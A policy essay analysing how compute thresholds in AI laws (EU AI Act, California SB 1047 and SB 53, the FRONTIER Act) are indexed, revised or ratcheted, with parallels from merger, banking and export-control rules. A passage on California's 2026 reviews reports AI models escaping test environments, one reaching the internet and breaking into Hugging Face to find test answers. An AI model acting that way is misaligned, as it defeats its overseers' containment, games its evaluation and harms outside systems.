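The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places extra duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits, on very large online platforms and search engines. A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

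Article 33 requires the European Commission to reset that number to 10% of the current EU population, rounded to the nearest million, when the population has risen or fallen by at least 5% since 2020 or since the last adjustment. The EU had about 447 million people in 2020, so the number stays the same until the population reaches about 470 million or drops to about 425 million. By 2025 the population was about 450 million, a change of less than 1%.

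Under this design, the Commission has to adopt a legal measure to change the number, but the law fixes when it must do so and sets the formula for the new number. The AI Act, which the same institutions adopted two years later, has no comparable formula.

Platforms have disputed how users are counted rather than how the threshold is indexed. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, reported about 83 million monthly users but argued that only those who saw products from outside sellers should count, which would have put it below the threshold. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando could not separate those users from the rest. A compute index would allow similar disputes over whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model.

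Under the Act, a platform keeps its status until it has stayed below the threshold for a full year. The American rule on shared directors similarly gives a director a year's grace if a change in a company's finances makes the position unlawful. A compute law could use either approach to stop developers from moving in and out of coverage with every threshold update.

### A cash threshold nobody indexed

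American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, which uses the reports to detect money laundering and tax evasion. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 without indexing it to inflation, and it stayed the same for more than half a century. Consumer prices rose about 7.3-fold between 1972 and 2023, so an indexed threshold would have reached about $73,000 by 2023.

The number of reports grew from about 13 million a year in the early 2000s to nearly 21 million in fiscal 2023. Inflation is one reason, but economic growth and changes in compliance also affect the count. The rule now covers many transactions that would have been far too small to report in 1972, although no official ever decided to include them.

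A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in the same way, but much faster. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows at an illustrative 4.5-fold a year, it increases 7.3-fold in about 16 months while the threshold stays the same.

### Why these indexes work, and whether compute qualifies

The merger index and the platform threshold have caused little trouble, largely because they rely on GNP and population figures that government statisticians produce for many unrelated purposes. The statisticians' methods are public, and a mistake would affect enough other users that somebody would probably notice. Even so, the FTC was late publishing new thresholds for shared directors after the government shutdown of 1995–96, although nobody doubted that a figure would appear. The delay was due partly to the shutdown and partly to a change in how the Commerce Department calculated national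 output.

No official statistic tracks AI compute. Epoch AI's database is the closest substitute, and it too exists for purposes other than setting thresholds. But Epoch has no legal duty to keep publishing it, so a law that relied on it would need a fallback. Confidential company reports to the regulator would be more accurate, but the companies would have an interest in the result.

Some thresholds in an AI law can be indexed to ordinary statistics. A revenue threshold such as Illinois's $500 million can follow a price index, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation. A compute threshold meant to keep the cost of a training run constant could follow official price indexes for computer equipment, but these cover many products besides AI chips and might track the price of training compute poorly.

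The statistics used in successful indexes also change slowly. Between the third quarters of 2003 and 2025, GNP grew by an average of about 4.6% a year. The largest yearly rise was about 10%, in 2021, and the largest fall was about 3%, in 2009. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, it would grow as much in eight months as GNP did in those 22 years.

The FTC can update its threshold on a relaxed timetable because GNP grows slowly. The threshold that took effect in February 2026 uses data up to September 2025 and will apply until early 2027, when the data will be more than 16 months old. GNP typically grows by about 6% over such a period, whereas training runs growing 4.5-fold a year would become almost eight times as large.

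GNP changes slowly, so each annual adjustment is small and an error in one has little effect. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) puts the 2026 increase at 5.93%. Only companies whose deals fall within that narrow band gain or lose a filing duty. The error in the 2021 figure mattered little for the same reason.

A compute index would have to adjust constantly to keep its corrections that small. At the same illustrative growth rate, the largest runs would pass the EU's 5% trigger in about 12 days and the FDIC's 8% trigger in about 19. An efficiency index with a cautious halving time of 18 months would move more slowly, but it would still fall by 8% in about two months, and a single yearly adjustment would cut the threshold by 37%. If the drafter picks the wrong halving time, the error will also be much larger than any in merger law.

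Finally, no regulated company can noticeably move GNP or the population of Europe. A $133.9 million merger is worth about 0.0004% of American GNP. Companies can still change their own position relative to the threshold, for instance by agreeing a price just below it, but they can't shift the threshold for others. Under a largest-run rule, a single release such as Grok-3 can shift the threshold for the whole industry, and even a rule based on the fifth-largest developer's run depends on a handful of regulated companies. An efficiency index is harder for one developer to move directly, but a developer could still influence the measured rate by publishing or withholding its methods and training totals.

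Compute therefore fails all four tests when the index follows the largest runs. A slow efficiency index does somewhat better on the size of corrections and resistance to manipulation, but it still lacks a dependable statistic. A formula could still work, but the merger index's good record is weak evidence that a compute index would run as smoothly without supervision.

### Why legislatures adopt indexes and when they undo them

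Even a well-designed index lasts only as long as the legislature tolerates it. In *Automatic Government* (1988), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argues that politicians let a formula make increases they could claim credit for themselves because they also want to avoid blame, and because some of them care more about controlling policy or spending than about claiming credit. An index can spare them a repeated, awkward vote and restrain colleagues who would otherwise be too generous.

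Social Security, the American public pension system, illustrates the second motive. Congress used to raise benefits by separate votes, often in election years. Many conservatives supported automatic increases in 1972 because they expected a formula to cost less than continued bidding between the parties. But the formula counted inflation twice for future retirees, and Congress had to correct it in 1977. Some people born just after the cutoff then received noticeably lower benefits than people slightly older, and complained for years.

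An index is hard to repeal when many people would lose something, which is why Congress has been reluctant to cut Social Security adjustments. Legislators are more willing to intervene when the automatic result embarrasses them or becomes too expensive. Congress gave its own members automatic pay adjustments in 1975 and then repeatedly voted to refuse them, because voters resented the increases even when a formula set them.

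Dairy price supports are a closer parallel to compute. The law tied the government's minimum price for milk to "parity", a measure based on the relationship between farm prices and farmers' costs in 1910–14. Farmers later learned to produce far more milk with the same resources, but parity did not adjust for this, so the guaranteed price became too generous. Farmers produced large surpluses, and by the early 1980s the government was spending about $2 billion a year to buy them. Congress cancelled a scheduled increase in 1981 and then abandoned the link to parity. A compute index that does not account for better training methods could go wrong for the same reason, because technical progress changes what the original number represents.

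The merger threshold has met little political resistance because it usually rises, which reduces companies' paperwork, and the people who might lose from a merger that regulators miss rarely know about it. When Congress rewrote the filing fees in 2022, it did not change the formula for the threshold.

By Weaver's reasoning, a compute threshold that rises with the largest training runs should also be fairly durable, since each adjustment would free some developers from their duties. An efficiency index would be more fragile because each adjustment would impose those duties on new, often smaller companies. These companies could blame the legislature for a burden nobody had voted on that year and ask it to suspend the formula. Legislators who want the threshold to fall may find each reduction easier to defend if an official has reviewed the evidence and explained the decision.

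## Revising the number by official judgment

Most compute thresholds for AI change only when somebody decides to change them. The laws and bills differ on who decides, what evidence they must weigh, how often they must review the number, who else has to agree, and whether silence counts as agreement. In the EU, a new number takes effect unless legislators object, while under one US Senate bill it would take effect only if legislators approved it.

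### Powers to change the number

Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies must report, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. The 10^26 figure applied until the Secretary chose something else. The order set no deadline and no criteria for the level, and Congress had no say. In September 2024, more than ten months after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that kept 10^26 for models. A power created by executive order can be used quickly because nobody else has to consent, but the next president can remove it just as quickly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule.

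Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no deadline for deciding whether an amendment is necessary. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, which lets it amend technical details of a law without reopening the whole text. Under Article 97, it consults experts from the member states, adopts the new number and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The new number takes effect unless either body objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Parliament and the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the threshold.

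The Commission can also deal with an outdated threshold case by case. It can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as test results and number of users, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified that way. These decisions can correct individual errors, but each takes staff time, and the old threshold still applies to every other company.

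South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies safety duties to systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold set by presidential decree, currently 10^26 FLOP. The cabinet has to discuss any new decree, but the National Assembly does not have to vote on it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is at the other extreme. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department could propose a new definition of these systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which needs majorities in both houses and the president's signature, just as a new statute does.

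American drafters cannot copy the European procedure unchanged, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress may not cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Congress can instead make an agency wait before a new number takes effect, which gives legislators time to pass a law against it. If they pass no such law, the number changes. Congress can also require its full approval for any change, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose.

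New York and Illinois put 10^26 in their statutes, so the obvious way to change the number is to pass another law. New York's legislature has shown it can revise an AI law quickly. It passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and, after negotiations with the governor, amended it before it took effect, but kept the 10^26 figure.

### SB 1047 and yearly regulations

California has tried more ways of revising the threshold than any other government. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have set the threshold at 10^26 operations until 2027. The state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating both this threshold and a second one, initially 3 × 10^25 operations, for companies that fine-tune someone else's covered model.

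A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each of the agency's regulations before it took effect. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. Members could not have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated. If the agency had missed its first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it adopted new ones.

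The bill also required the agency to choose a threshold that covered models posing a significant risk of causing or enabling "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. In choosing it, the agency had to consider similar federal thresholds, comments from outside groups, and the compute used to train covered models identified as likely to cause such harm. The last factor is flawed because covered models are by definition above the threshold, so the agency could use their compute totals to show that the threshold was too low but not that it was too high. The agency would have had to look for evidence about smaller models under its more general duty to reflect technological developments and scientific literature.

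The agency could change the compute threshold but not a separate cost threshold, which would also have limited what it could achieve. A model counted only if its training cost more than $100 million, a figure the bill adjusted each year for inflation using California's consumer price index. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs less than that, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would probably have covered few extra models. The inflation adjustment would have raised the cost threshold even as better methods and cheaper chips made a given capability less expensive to reach.

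Newsom argued in his veto message that AI regulation must keep pace with the technology. The bill he vetoed would have let officials revise its compute threshold every year, a power missing from the law he signed a year later.

### How SB 53 lost its power to revise

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June. Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, then used SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law. Two legislative analyses, written eight weeks apart, show how the revision clause changed.

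The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the July version of the bill covered "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General could redefine the term by regulation each year. The original definition would have applied until the first regulation, as in SB 1047, but unlike SB 1047, SB 53 did not require a board to approve the new definition.

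An important limit on the Attorney General's power was that the definition had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI development. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create a substantial risk of catastrophe, the Attorney General had to report promptly to the legislature with a proposal. Only a new statute could then bring those developers under the law. This division made sense because it let an official keep the number current but not extend the law to a different kind of company.

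The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the deletion of the Attorney General's power among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Wiener also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the independent audits planned for 2030 and excluded models below the compute threshold. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

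The final law replaces the Attorney General's power with a requirement that the California Department of Technology give the legislature yearly recommendations. In September 2025, the Governor of California (2025) announced this as a duty to recommend "appropriate updates to the law". The statute, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, more narrowly requires recommendations on whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", which contains the 10^26 figure, "frontier developer", and "large frontier developer", which contains the $500 million figure. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027.

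The department must take five things into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the department must align with it as far as that is consistent with the purposes of California's law.
2. Comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. How early a company can tell whether the law will cover it, preferably before it starts training or releases a model.
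4. How complicated it is to work out who is covered, with a preference for simpler tests.
5. Whether outsiders can verify the answer without relying on the developer.

The last three factors favour keeping some kind of compute threshold, because a developer can calculate training compute in advance and an outsider can sometimes check it. None of the five helps much in choosing the level, so the department has to rely on the general instruction that the definitions should reflect technological developments and that "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Because "frontier" can mean the most compute or the most capability, the department could cite that instruction for either a higher number or a lower one.

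On the first factor, the July text required the Attorney General only to take federal thresholds into account, whereas the final law requires the department to align with them. If Congress adopted 10^25, as Anthropic proposed in June, the department would have a strong reason to recommend 10^25 too.

The final section also omits the duty to warn the legislature about small or lagging developers who might cause a catastrophe. The department can still raise the subject in its report, but the law no longer requires anyone to. This omission is significant if better training methods are making dangerous capabilities cheaper to reach.

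### California's reviews in 2026

The Department of Technology had not filed its first report when the state last updated its public list in August 2026. The list's entry for these reports, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives due dates up to 2039 but no filing dates. The first deadline is still a few weeks away.

The department's method of collecting evidence is already a concern. The department said it would review only comments submitted through its online form before 1 June 2026. McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models came six months after that deadline. The department can still consider it, because the statute requires an assessment of recent evidence, but other companies and researchers have no formal opportunity to respond.

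On the form, the department also asked people to leave out confidential and proprietary information and warned that it might publish every response under the sender's name. A company that keeps its training compute secret would be unlikely to reveal it there. The rest of SB 53 does not provide this information either. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, covering matters such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the report does not have to include training compute.

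Developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office's first anonymised summary of incidents is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, the same day as the Department of Technology's recommendations, so the department cannot count on having the published summary when it writes its own report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law may well do that for incidents and safety practices, but it provides little evidence of how many capable models fall just below 10^26.

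A second, faster review began in September 2026, when Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and required it to cover four subjects: independent inspectors inside AI companies, independent verification of companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a broader definition of the incidents companies must report. The compute threshold was not on the list, although the agency could add other subjects.

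The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations. They include safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown powers, more incident reporting and a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors, but no change to the 10^26 threshold. The announcement also calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If the legislature took that literally, the compute threshold would matter much less, because companies would have some duties whatever size of model they trained. But legislators may well hesitate to apply such standards to every small company that trains a model, and they would then still need some kind of threshold.

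The announcement also refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. In the best known, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a model being tested reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) attributes the break-in to OpenAI agents and reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

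McCandlish blamed reliance on 10^26 for leaving the incident outside the rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident is another possible explanation. Loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in to find test answers would probably fall outside all of these categories even if the model had taken 10^27 FLOP to train.

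The July version of SB 53 defined an incident more broadly. It counted loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which might have covered the break-in. Legislators narrowed the definition in the same round of amendments that removed the Attorney General's power. The governor's order was therefore right to focus on that definition, and the Hugging Face case is weak evidence for lowering the compute threshold.

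California's next change will depend on a new governor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature from January to carry out the November recommendations. Congress is also considering bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and the Department of Technology would have to take any federal definition into account.

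Even a prompt legislature would probably need most of a year to change the number. California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the legislature accepted the department's first recommendation in 2027, the new number would normally apply from January 2028, about 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the largest training runs would grow about elevenfold in that time, and better methods would cut the compute needed for a given capability almost sixfold. The department could allow for the delay by recommending a number for 2028 rather than for the day it writes its report, but it would then have to forecast the trends that make indexing difficult.

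A proposed state ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses a compute threshold as one of its tests for covering a company. The threshold is 10^26 operations or an adjusted number that a commission sets by regulation. This would return the power to change the number to an agency, as in SB 1047.

### What officials have done with these powers

No official is known to have changed an AI training threshold under any of these powers, although some are too new to judge.

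| Law or bill | Who sets a new number | When | Who else must agree | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | Regularly, no fixed date | Nobody | Proposed rule kept 10^26; order revoked after 15 months |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | When necessary | Parliament and Council can each block it | Still 10^25 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | President, by decree | Any time | Cabinet must discuss it | 10^26 set for January 2026 start |
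| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency | Yearly from 2027 | Board of Frontier Models | Vetoed |
| SB 53, July 2025 text | Attorney General | Yearly from 2027 | Nobody | Removed from the bill |
| SB 53, final law | Legislature, after yearly advice | First advice due 1 January 2027 | Governor signs, or legislature overrides a veto | Still 10^26 |
| New York and Illinois | Legislature | Any time | Governor signs, or legislature overrides a veto | Both laws start on 1 January 2027 |
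| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy proposes | No change without Congress | Both houses and the president | Not enacted |

The European record is the most informative. The Commission has had the power to revise the threshold since August 2024. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that it had not committed to an update, and no later account of its position has been published. If the Commission adopted a delegated act today, the ordinary three-month objection period would run into March 2027.

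The formal procedure explains only a few months of that delay. The Commission chose several new compute figures in about three months when companies needed them before a fixed date. It opened a consultation on guidelines for general-purpose models in April 2025 and published the guidelines in July, including 10^23 FLOP as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. Guidelines are easier to issue because they do not amend the law and Parliament cannot block them, but Article 51(3) also sets no deadline for the Commission to act. The Act's conflicting aims probably add to the delay, since raising or lowering the number invites objections and leaving it alone requires no explanation.

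### Computer exports in the 1990s

The United States has a longer record of revising a computing limit by judgment in its export controls on powerful computers. Officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit.

In early 1994 the Clinton administration raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. In October 1995 it announced a new system with four groups of countries. Close allies faced no speed limit, and the last group faced a near-total ban. The third group included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and it caused most of the arguments. Exporters to those countries needed a licence above these speeds:

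| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In a little over six years, the civilian limit rose 27-fold and the military limit rose 95-fold. The limits stayed the same for almost four years, and then presidents announced five increases in 30 months.

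Congress had intervened during the long gap. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Exporters had to determine whether a buyer was civilian or military, and critics saw the sale as proof that exporters could not be trusted to do so. In a defence law of November 1997, Congress required companies to notify the government before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group. The president could raise that figure, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days.

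The wait before a new threshold took effect was too long for the pace of the industry. The notification threshold announced in July 1999 took effect in January 2000, and President Clinton announced the next increase on 1 February. During that wait, Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so fast that the government classed it as a weapon. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

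The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the executive branch for Congress, repeatedly criticised how officials justified the new limits. In September 1998 it examined the decision announced in 1995, for which officials had relied heavily on a Stanford University study. The study concluded that the government could no longer control computers below a certain speed because they were so widely available. The auditors found that the study offered too little evidence for this conclusion and had not assessed how countries of concern might use the computers for military purposes. They wanted the Defense Department to do that assessment.

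In December 2000 the auditors concluded that the whole system was ineffective. A buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster as powerful as a controlled one, so a limit on each machine no longer restricted the total computing power a country could assemble, and changing the number could not fix this. The auditors recommended that experts look for other ways to protect national security. The government kept using MTOPS until 2006, when it switched to a different measure of speed.

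In August 2002 the auditors reviewed the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. They found that the president's report to Congress again focused on which computers would soon be widely available and lacked a proper analysis of the military uses of computers between the old and new limits.

Availability was a legitimate reason to raise an export limit, since refusing a licence achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere. The new limits may have been right, but the officials who set them had not done the analysis needed to know, even though the law required them to justify each change. Congress could delay an increase but had no easy way to demand a better justification.

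AI regulators could make the same mistake with less excuse. The fact that many companies can now train a model above 10^25 FLOP shows that the threshold is burdensome, not that those models are safe. Distillation and extra computation at the time of use are also parallels to clusters, and a regulator who only adjusts the threshold will not notice them.

### Steps in a good review

A review needs to be quick enough that its evidence is still current when the new number takes effect. The following sequence would take about six months. At the illustrative rates, the compute used in the largest runs would roughly double in that time, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a little over 40%.

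1. The law fixes three dates: when evidence closes, when the official must decide and when a new number takes effect. It also keeps the old number in force if the official misses the deadline, as SB 1047 did, and requires a published explanation for the delay.
2. The law names one purpose for the threshold, such as covering models above a stated level of danger. Article 51(3) does not do this.
3. Developers report their training compute in confidence, along with results from tests of dangerous abilities. Companies somewhat below the threshold have to report too. For a threshold of 10^26, the reporting line might be 10^25, since otherwise the official will learn only about models the law already covers.
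4. The official compares several candidate numbers, including the current one, against a list of actual models. For 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and 3 × 10^26, the comparison would show which companies gain or lose duties, which dangerous models remain outside and what compliance would cost the newly covered companies.
5. Independent experts check whether training compute still predicts the danger well enough to be useful. If it does not, the official recommends a different test to the legislature.
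6. The official publishes a draft with reasons, takes comments for a month or so and then publishes the decision, including the reasons for keeping the old number if it stays. Confidential totals can appear as ranges or counts.

Developers should be able to challenge facts about their own models, but the official also needs evidence from other sources because developers have the most to gain from a particular answer. Independent testers should check developers' claims about what their models can do, and cloud providers can confirm how much compute the developers used. Whoever makes or approves the decision could also have a stake in it, which is why SB 1047 barred board members from holding a financial interest in regulated companies.

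Publishing reasons for leaving the number unchanged may be the easiest improvement to make to any existing law. When the Commission keeps the 10^25 threshold without publishing a review, outsiders cannot tell whether it examined the evidence and thinks the number is right, cannot agree on whether to raise or lower it, or has not examined the evidence at all. Without stated reasons, companies cannot plan and critics have no argument to answer.

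### Signs of a failing review

A long period without a decision is one warning sign, especially if large changes then follow quickly. The export limits tripled between August 2000 and January 2001. Companies cannot easily plan for changes that large, and officials have little time to study the effects of one change before making the next.

The content of the reasons matters more than their timing. If an official's explanation describes how many companies object to the threshold, or how common the covered models have become, but barely mentions what those models can do, the official has probably lost sight of the review's purpose. Auditors found this fault in the export decisions of both 1995 and 2002, so it persisted through staff changes and a new president. An independent auditor can at least expose the fault, and a drafter could require an audit report before the new number takes effect.

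A third problem is that a review can follow every step and still rest on poor evidence, which is harder to spot from the published report. If companies volunteered most of the figures, if nobody looked at models below the threshold, or if data collection ended a year before the decision, the official may be choosing a precise number from very little information. California's first review is at risk of all three. Its report should show whether the department found training totals for models just below 10^26 and whether it considered what companies disclosed after June. If it did neither, a recommendation to keep 10^26 would give the legislature little evidence about whether the number is still right.

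## Letting the threshold move one way or both ways

Some authorities that control a compute threshold, such as the European Commission, can raise or lower it. Others can move it in only one direction, under a rule called a one-way ratchet. For example, a bill in the US House of Representatives would let the threshold rise but not fall.

### The power in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for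 a yearly audit. For developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation would also judge whether their safety practices were adequate.

Under Section 3(f), the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending amounts. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the same power and adds that the increases are "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk".

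The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to lower the threshold. It does not expressly forbid decreases, but an agency can change a number in a statute only if Congress lets it, so lowering the threshold below 10^26 would take a new law. It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could undo an earlier increase. Agencies can normally repeal their own regulations, so an Under Secretary who had raised the threshold to 10^27 could argue that a repeal would restore the 10^26 in the statute. On that reading, the threshold can move freely above a floor of 10^26. An opponent would reply that the power covers increases only, which would make every increase permanent unless Congress acts. A drafter who wants to limit decreases should state whether the Under Secretary may reverse earlier increases.

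The bill's criteria for setting the thresholds do not fit a power only to raise them. The Under Secretary must set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California's law does, and leaves out the rest. The Under Secretary must also take account of better algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower a threshold meant to track danger. Suppose better methods made 5 × 10^25 operations enough to train a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The right threshold would then be below 10^26, but the Under Secretary could not lower it. Nor would the Under Secretary have to mention the problem in the review due at least every two years, because the bill requires a published decision only on whether to increase the thresholds.

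An upward-only power is easier to defend for the revenue and spending amounts, which inflation erodes, than for a count of operations.

Two other parts of the bill would make it harder to compensate for a compute threshold that is too high. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk only if it is a "frontier model", meaning one above the compute threshold. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If courts read that ban to include models below 10^26, only Congress could fill the gap left by the high threshold.

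The clause also needs tidying. It refers to definitions by letter, although the bill numbers them. It also directs the Under Secretary to weigh the effect on companies subject to sections 5 and 6 but omits section 4, which contains the basic duties.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to House committees on 23 July. According to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan issued a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so the July wording may change. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and that would be a good time to reconsider the word "increase".

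### The case for each direction

An upward-only rule protects the companies that the legislature chose to leave out. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on a handful of companies and lets smaller ones build technology instead of dealing with federal red tape. Under an upward-only rule, a startup planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be sure that no regulator would lower the threshold and bring it under the law halfway through. That certainty matters to investors, who may wait years for a return.

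An upward-only rule also stops an agency from bringing more models under its authority by lowering the threshold. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would have added about 30 models from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. An official might have good reasons to do this, but might also expect more blame for missing one dangerous model than for imposing unnecessary paperwork on 30 harmless ones. The rule leaves that decision to elected legislators. The July 2025 text of California's SB 53 similarly required the Attorney General to go back to the legislature before extending the law to poorer developers.

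The drawback is that a review can only maintain or reduce coverage. Companies that want an exemption have a reason to take part in every review, while people worried about smaller models can at best prevent a reduction. To expand coverage, they have to persuade Congress, which may take years to act.

A downward-only rule suits people who expect danger to appear with less and less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. The draft would also restrict research into better training algorithms, because these would let developers reach dangerous capabilities below the limits. A government that took this view would not want a later official to relax the limit under commercial pressure.

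There is also a technical argument for a downward-only rule. Developers do not forget published improvements in training methods, so the least compute that can produce a given capability should never rise. Any estimate that shows it rising is probably wrong, and a downward-only rule would ignore it. But this argument does not account for changes in how dangerous a given capability is. If society became much better at resisting AI-assisted attacks, a threshold that could not rise would keep imposing duties on models that were no longer dangerous enough to justify them.

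Two-way adjustment lets officials correct mistakes in either direction. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, strongly supports the FRONTIER Act but thinks the Under Secretary should at least be able to move the compute threshold both ways. He warns against assuming that progress will always come from bigger training runs. McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP supports his warning. Even if one larger model made Anthropic a frontier developer, the bill's duties would not extend to the company's smaller models.

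King considers two possibilities: better algorithms might spread through the industry, or only one developer might have them. Lowering the threshold works better in the first case, where it covers the newly capable models. In the second, it also covers competitors' models that are the same size but much weaker. King also suggests covering any model that scores high enough on approved tests of dangerous capability, which would deal with that one developer more precisely.

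The freedom to correct mistakes would have mattered in late 2026 if an Under Secretary had relied on figures like Sacks's 10^27 for leading models and raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26. McCandlish's disclosure would then have been a good reason to reconsider, but a strict ratchet would have prevented the Under Secretary from lowering the threshold.

A threshold that can move both ways gives companies less certainty, because a developer just below it has to allow for the chance that it will fall. The American merger threshold has fallen twice without much trouble, but by less than 3% each time, whereas a compute threshold could easily fall by half.

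### How a ratchet turns noise into bias

Any estimate of the right threshold contains some error. Under a two-way rule, the next review tends to replace an estimate that is too high with a lower one. A ratchet, which lets the threshold move in only one direction, keeps errors in that direction and discards the others, so the threshold drifts away from the right value even if every estimate is unbiased.

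Suppose the right threshold is 10^26 FLOP and never changes. Officials estimate it afresh each year, with independent errors, and about two-thirds of the estimates fall between half and twice the true value. On a logarithmic scale the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling. The average highest estimate is then

true value × 2^m

where *m* is the average of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For five draws *m* is 1.163, and 2^1.163 is about 2.2. An upward-only rule therefore leaves the threshold at about 2.2 × 10^26 on average after the fifth estimate. These are geometric averages, which treat a doubling and a halving as errors of equal size.

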